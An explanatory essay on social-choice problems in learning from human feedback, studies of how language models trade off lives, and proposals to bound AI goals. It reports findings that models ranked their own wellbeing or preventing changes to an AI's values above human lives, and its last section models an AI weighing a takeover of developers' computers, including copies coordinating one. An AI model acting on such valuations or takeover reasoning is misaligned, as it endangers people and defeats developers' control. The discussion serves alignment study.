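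With balanced data, the order of the scores is separable, but indifferent raters still affect how strongly tuning favours the better answer, and so how often users receive it. If three of four raters prefer A to B, A's score exceeds B's by ln 3. At the standard strength of tuning in this formula, a model that began with even chances would produce A 75% of the time. Adding four indifferent raters, whose votes split evenly, would reduce A's share of the vote to five eighths, and the model would produce A 62.5% of the time.

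Even with separability across raters, the choice between two answers can also depend on which other answers are included. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes Kenneth Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Borda count, which scores each answer by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, violates this condition. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, but Borda count ranks B higher because B wins seven comparisons across all three pairs and A wins six. Adding near copies of C would widen B's lead, and language models can easily produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions,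 though someone must then decide which answers count as similar.

### Reward models that generalise across questions

So far each answer could have its own score. Real reward models must also score answers to questions that nobody has rated, so they use the same parameters to score every answer. These shared parameters give strangers another way to influence the result.

Suppose a simple reward model learns only how much raters like long answers. Six of ten raters prefer the long answer to a cooking question, and eight of ten other people prefer the short answer to a tax question. Across both questions, 12 of the 20 choices favour short answers, so the model scores the short answer higher on both. People who never ask about cooking have overruled those who do, even though both questions received the same number of ratings. A model that could learn a separate preference for each topic would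 avoid this particular mistake, but any model that generalises must share some parameters across topics.

Sharing parameters can make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that score an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a learned weight. They prove that the standard way of fitting these models violates two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to match the majority on every pair, provided that some choice of weights can do this. Borda count itself satisfies the first axiom but not the second.

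A small example shows how unanimity fails. Answers P, Q and R have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of raters want the highest total of the two features, so they rank P first and R last. The rest want as little as possible of the first feature, so they rank the answers in reverse. The best-fitting reward model scores Q halfway between P and R, which is possible only if the second feature has no weight. Suppose we then add a near copy of each answer, and R's copy has features (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers this copy to R, because it has a higher total and less of the first feature. But the reward model still gives almost all the weight to the first feature, so it scores the copy lower than R.

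Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for two more flexible kinds of model, polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They explain that a model can separate scores only to a limited extent, and that comparisons which are frequent, or between very different answers, have more influence on how it separates them. For linear models, they restore Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, though majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting method instead, and its algorithm produces fewer violations of both axioms than the standard one.

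Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity is much more likely among three principles than among thousands of raters, so the failure matters more in their setting. Evenly spread comparisons wouldn't fix the cooking and tax example, however, because the raters in it want opposite things from a single feature.

### How far average welfare can fall

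Even a developer who cares only about average utility may fall well short of the best possible average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers with some noise, where a number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average the method achieves.

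If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At β = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. So even with unlimited raters, the result may have only 39% of the best average utility, because choices are a poor measure of how strongly people prefer an answer. A small minority who love an answer can produce the same win rates as a large majority who slightly prefer other answers.

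RLHF can do much worse when tuning must keep the model close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose 97% of users value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3% value only B, at 1. With β = 5, A wins 71% of direct comparisons with B. But if raters nearly always compare A or B with C, B gets the higher score, because it wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%. If the original model hardly ever produces C, tuning mostly chooses between A and B, and it favours B. Average utility falls to about 0.03, whereas A would have given 0.194.

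*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It skips the scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. But it fails the condition on indifferent voters. In the example with Ann, Bob and Dave, it produces each answer a third of the time. Once Cleo and Eve join, A beats both other answers, so the method always produces A. The method with the best guarantee for average utility therefore lets people who are indifferent between A and B decide between them, which Borda count doesn't do with balanced data. I think this is a real drawback, but a smaller one than an exponential loss of welfare.

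Other objectives need more information. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that people's utilities are linear in known features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to account for inequality. For example, two answers each win half the time whether everyone is indifferent between them or half the people strongly prefer each one. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also say how strong their preference is, reveal the whole distribution of utilities. A developer who wants a prioritarian objective therefore needs a different kind of dataset as well as a different formula.

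### Values that concern a whole rule

All these methods learn from judgements about one question at a time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* argues that such judgements can't capture some values, even when one person makes all the judgements. People often care about a whole *decision rule*, which assigns an output to every input the system might receive.

Suppose two identical goods arrive one after the other, and each must go to Ann or Bob. An egalitarian wants each person to receive one. If asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian would say Ann if Bob will get the second, and Bob if Ann will. These considerations are equally strong, so they cancel, as they do for the second good. The paper proves that if a value always cancels like this, the person's comparisons look the same, apart from the amount of noise, as they would if the person didn't hold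 the value, so no learning method can recover it from them.

The learned rule can be far from what a person wants. Suppose someone puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on helping family, and Ann is a relative. Only helping family affects the comparisons, so the learned rule gives both goods to Ann. By this person's standards, that rule scores 0.1, while giving each person one good would score 0.95.

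Other values also produce misleading judgements. Someone might want 55% of the goods to go to Ann and 45% to Bob, and measure the shortfall by adding the squared differences from these targets. If Bob will get the second good, giving the first to Ann rather than Bob reduces the shortfall by 0.6. If Ann will get the second, giving the first to Bob rather than Ann reduces it by only 0.4. A person who averages the two cases will favour Ann each time, so the learner will again give her both goods.

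Separability here is across inputs, meaning that the better output for one input doesn't depend on what the rule does with the others. If each input affects exactly one person, and each person appears in exactly one input, this is the same as separability across persons. In the example, Ann and Bob appear in both inputs, so a rule can have one property without the other. Adding up the square roots of the number of goods each person receives is separable across persons. But it also ranks one good each above two for one person, by 2 to 1.41, and the evidence for it cancels in the same way. So the loss of a value in local comparisons doesn't show that the person making them rejects separability across persons. Conversely, a rule that scores each input by the worst result among the people it affects, then adds up these scores, is separable across inputs but not across the people within one.

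For language models, this means that a rater can tell the developer which of two answers is better, but not that good answers should be spread fairly among users. The paper suggests asking people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weight of each. The hard part is turning those words into formulas. The paper also recommends letting people report that they are undecided. In 20 interviews about allocating kidneys, 18 participants showed signs of indecision, which a forced choice would have hidden.

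### One shared model or many

If people want different answers and each answer affects only the person who receives it, a developer doesn't need a compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two answers. Half of users get a utility of 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any mixture of the two answers that is the same for everyone has an average utility of 0.5, while a system that knows which answer each user values can reach an average of 1.

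Separate models work well for groups that don't overlap. But if users can belong to any combination of ten groups, there may be 1,024 combinations, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model that takes a user's groups into account. Given enough data, its distortion within every group is no higher than the best general guarantee for a whole population. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, versus 1.28 for Nash learning with one mixture for everyone.

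These arrangements remove different kinds of dependence on strangers:

| Arrangement | Influence it removes | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | Everyone's preferences affect every user's answers |
| Separate models for separate groups | Ratings from outside the group | Preferences of other members |
| One model that knows each user's groups | The need to give everyone the same answer | Ratings from people in overlapping groups |
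| A separate model for each user | All other people's ratings | Shared capacity, and effects of other users' answers |

Some of the remaining influence is harmless. A personalised model may use Cleo's ratings to guess what Ann would like. If Cleo's ratings are good evidence about Ann, this doesn't violate separability, because they change the estimate of Ann's welfare and not how much her welfare counts. But if Ann is unlike Cleo, the guess will be wrong and Ann will get worse answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that one user's data may be useless for learning another's preferences. A separate model for each user avoids this error but has to learn from far fewer ratings.

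Personalisation can't settle decisions that affect several people, such as who should receive a kidney. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose learning each person's preferences separately and openly choosing a rule for combining them. One option is to hold a vote on each decision. Under the voting rules they describe, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but votes don't measure how much people care. Another option is to maximise total utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose across all the decisions. The right choice in one case can then depend on who lost in the others, so the developer must apply the limit to the whole rule.

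## How language models value numbers of lives, and proposals to bound AI goals

Developers who tune a language model on people's ratings don't directly choose how it trades some lives against others. Researchers have tried to infer those trade-offs from the finished model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked most questions ten times and put the options in both orders.

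They then treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with its own mean m and variance v, and looked for the means and variances that best predicted the choices. If two outcomes have means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the model should choose the first with probability

$$\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. Utilities fitted the larger models' choices well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples had cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

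### From choices to exchange rates

To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many units of a good each option contained, such as the number of lives saved in one country. For each good X they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X,$$

and discarded goods that it fitted poorly. The close fits they display are for amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about numbers of lives.

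They compared the curves and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny valuing some nationalities more than others when asked directly.

A single exchange rate describes two groups only if their curves have the same slope. Otherwise, which group's members count for more can depend on how many people are saved. Suppose the curves are ln N for group X and 0.8 ln N + 1 for group Y. Saving 10 people in X is then as good as saving about 5 in Y, but saving 1,000 in X is as good as saving about 1,600 in Y.

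### What a logarithmic curve implies

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 10 lives saved to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The slope at N is a/N, for a constant a. Saving one more person therefore counts about a hundredth as much when 1,000 others are saved as when 10 are, although that person gains just as much in both cases.

Logarithmic value has no upper limit, but it grows extremely slowly. A system might have to choose between saving 10 people for sure and a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a huge number of people and otherwise saves one. If value is the number of lives saved, the gamble is better once the huge number exceeds about nine million. If value is the logarithm of that number, it has to exceed 10^1,000,000. A system with logarithmic values would be fanatical in principle, but not about any number of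 people likely to exist. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula can't describe a rescue that might save nobody.

Dividing up a decision can reverse the result even without risk. Under the two curves above, a system that must save either 1,000 people in X or 1,000 in Y saves X, which scores 6.9 against 6.5 for Y. If the choice is instead split among a hundred copies of the system, each choosing between 10 of those people in X and 10 in Y, every copy saves Y, which scores 2.8 against 2.3 for X. An additive rule with a fixed weight for each group would give the same answer both times.

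Whether strangers affect the choice depends on whom N counts. Suppose the choice is between saving 10 people for sure and an even chance of saving 1 or 50. If N counts only the people saved by this choice, the sure option is better, because by expected logarithm the gamble is worth the same as saving about 7.1 people for sure. If N also counts 1,000 people whom someone else will save anyway, the gamble is better, because it is worth the same as a certain total of about 1,025, while the sure option gives a total of 1,010.

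The exchange-rate experiment can't distinguish these two readings, because each option mentions only one good. Researchers could test separability directly by adding the same unaffected people to both options and checking whether the model's choice changed.

A good logarithmic fit also doesn't prove that the model values additional lives less. The fitted distances between outcomes depend partly on how consistently the model chooses, so the curve might flatten because the model responds weakly to differences between large numbers. Lotteries could help distinguish these explanations. Someone who values lives logarithmically is indifferent between saving 100 people for sure and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, whereas someone who values each additional life equally takes the gamble, which saves 505 on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued lotteries closer to the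 expected utility of their outcomes, but this general result doesn't settle the shape of the curve for lives.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much more likely models are to sacrifice some people as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost improves. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B responded to the ratio when they read the scenario as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to it even when the scenario was presented in images, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B hardly responded in any format. The analysis gives sacrificing one person to save two the same benefit score as sacrificing two to save four. That fits a logarithmic view, on which only the ratio matters, but on a simple count of lives the second trade is twice as good. The results therefore show that some models respond to numbers, but not which of these rules describes them better.

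### Whether the choices survive a change of question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they estimated stayed similar when they changed the prompt's language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, or added long stretches of unrelated computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But a particular exchange rate can still change a lot, because a high correlation over many outcomes mostly reflects agreement about which outcomes are far better than others.

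Allowing a neutral answer made a much bigger difference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a scale with four answers, each favouring one side or the other. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found a hierarchy of countries. When they added a middle answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

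Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. When forced to choose, a model sometimes picks "A" whichever option comes first, which they interpret as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of their utilities. But averaging doesn't remove a slight tilt towards one country, which a forced choice can turn into a consistent ranking. The neutral answers are also ambiguous, because GPT-4o may have learned in training to decline to rank nationalities. Even so, if a model stops ranking lives when given the option, its forced choices are poor evidence of a strong preference.

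Other models also choose such options often. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A model that answers "depends" might have a firm preference once it knew more about the case, so that answer differs from indifference, but neither answer gives an exchange rate.

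The task a model is working on also affects how it values outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models could reason before answering. Their rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The value of a human life relative to money typically varied by a factor of about 1.9.

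Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. In the Reddit, news and neutral contexts, it did so for none. The outcomes concerned a single death or one additional year of life, so they don't test whether value grows logarithmically with the number of lives.

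These findings are compatible with the earlier robustness checks. In a related experiment on attitudes to countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 10% of tests, while changing the task did so in 37%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 moral dilemmas into English reversed between two and six answers for each of eight models, though the models' relative positions stayed largely the same.

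Researchers have extended the method to newer models, but not always to the same question. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and others. It ranks people, companies and countries by models' answers to questions such as which of two countries' growing influence they would welcome more. The scores use the Elo scale used in chess, so a gap of 400 points between two countries means odds of ten to one that the model picks the higher-ranked one. The gap doesn't measure how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in the other. The scores also exclude refusals, so they don't show how often a model declined to choose.

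### What an exchange rate cannot predict

In the original prompt, a model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but it isn't told that saving one group means letting the other die. Its answer could therefore reflect both the value it places on the lives and what it infers from the rescue about the rest of the world, such as the quality of a country's hospitals.

Besides choices between "A" and "B", Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities are not just an artefact of one answer format. But naming a painting is different from allocating ambulances, where the system would have medical information, instructions, legal duties and human supervisors. Even switching from an essay to a Reddit post can change the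 rates substantially, so we can't conclude from GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure that it would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person.

Training can change a model's choices, at least within the test. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Similar training might teach models particular trade-offs, including a limit on how much they value further gains.

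### Why limit what an AI wants

The case for such a limit is that an AI with little more to gain has less reason to take extreme gambles or seize resources. Suppose an AI can either cooperate with its developers and get 1,000 units of whatever it values, or try to take over their computers, with a 10% chance of getting a million units and a 90% chance of getting nothing. If value is proportional to the number of units, the takeover attempt has an expected value of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for cooperating. If n units are instead worth n/(n + 100), cooperating has a value of 0.91 and the attempt has an expected value of 0.10. This second goal is also *satiable*, meaning that a modest amount nearly satisfies it. Developers could provide 90% of the greatest possible value with 900 units.

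Risk aversion doesn't require an upper limit. An AI that valued n units at ln(1 + n) would still cooperate unless the prize exceeded about 10³⁰ units. But a large enough prize would always change its choice, whereas no prize would under the bounded function.

However, a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It could keep acquiring computers to check that it had counted correctly. If more computers raise its probability of success from 99% to 99.9%, they increase its expected value, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them. A satiable goal therefore needs to include a penalty for using resources or interfering with people.

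Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for *quantilizers* limits the search for good actions rather than the value of outcomes. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from, for example, the top 1%. Its expected harm is then at most 100 times that of the original distribution. With an additive utility function, unaffected people add the same amount to every action's score, so they don't change which actions are in the top 1%. But the guarantee is weak if the original distribution gives catastrophic actions even a small probability.

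### Where the bound falls

The effect of a bound depends on what it limits. Suppose each unit in the takeover example is one good life that the AI can save, worth 1. The table applies the bound n/(n + 100) in every row except the second, where each person's contribution has its own limit.

| What the bound limits | Which option is better? | Can unaffected people change this? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own reward | Cooperating, 0.91 to 0.10 | Only if the reward depends on their welfare |
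| Each person's welfare | Takeover, 100,000 to 1,000 | No |
| The difference the AI makes | Cooperating, 0.91 to 0.10 | No |
| The world's total welfare | Cooperating if nobody else exists | Yes |

A bound on each person's welfare keeps the objective separable, but it provides no protection here, because the attempt might save so many people.

A bound on the world's total has the opposite problem. Adding a billion good lives elsewhere, all unaffected by the choice, makes the takeover attempt about 100 times as valuable as cooperating, just as background lives made the rescue gamble worth taking earlier. The bound then no longer provides the caution it was supposed to. To predict whether the AI would gamble, a developer would have to know how well the rest of the world was going.

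Limiting the AI's own reward avoids this problem if the reward is something like a payment for finishing a task. But if the reward is the number of people the AI has helped, that number affects its choices as the number of distant strangers did before. An AI that had already helped a billion people would again favour the takeover. If the reward were strictly capped at 1,000 people, an AI that had reached the cap would gain nothing by helping another person, however badly that person needed help.

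A limit on the difference the AI makes does not depend on strangers' welfare, but it has the same weakness as the organisation that split its decision among 1,000 departments. Many copies of an AI, each with its own limit, could join a takeover attempt that a single system with the same limit would refuse. The limit would have to cover all the copies together, so each would need to know what the others are doing.
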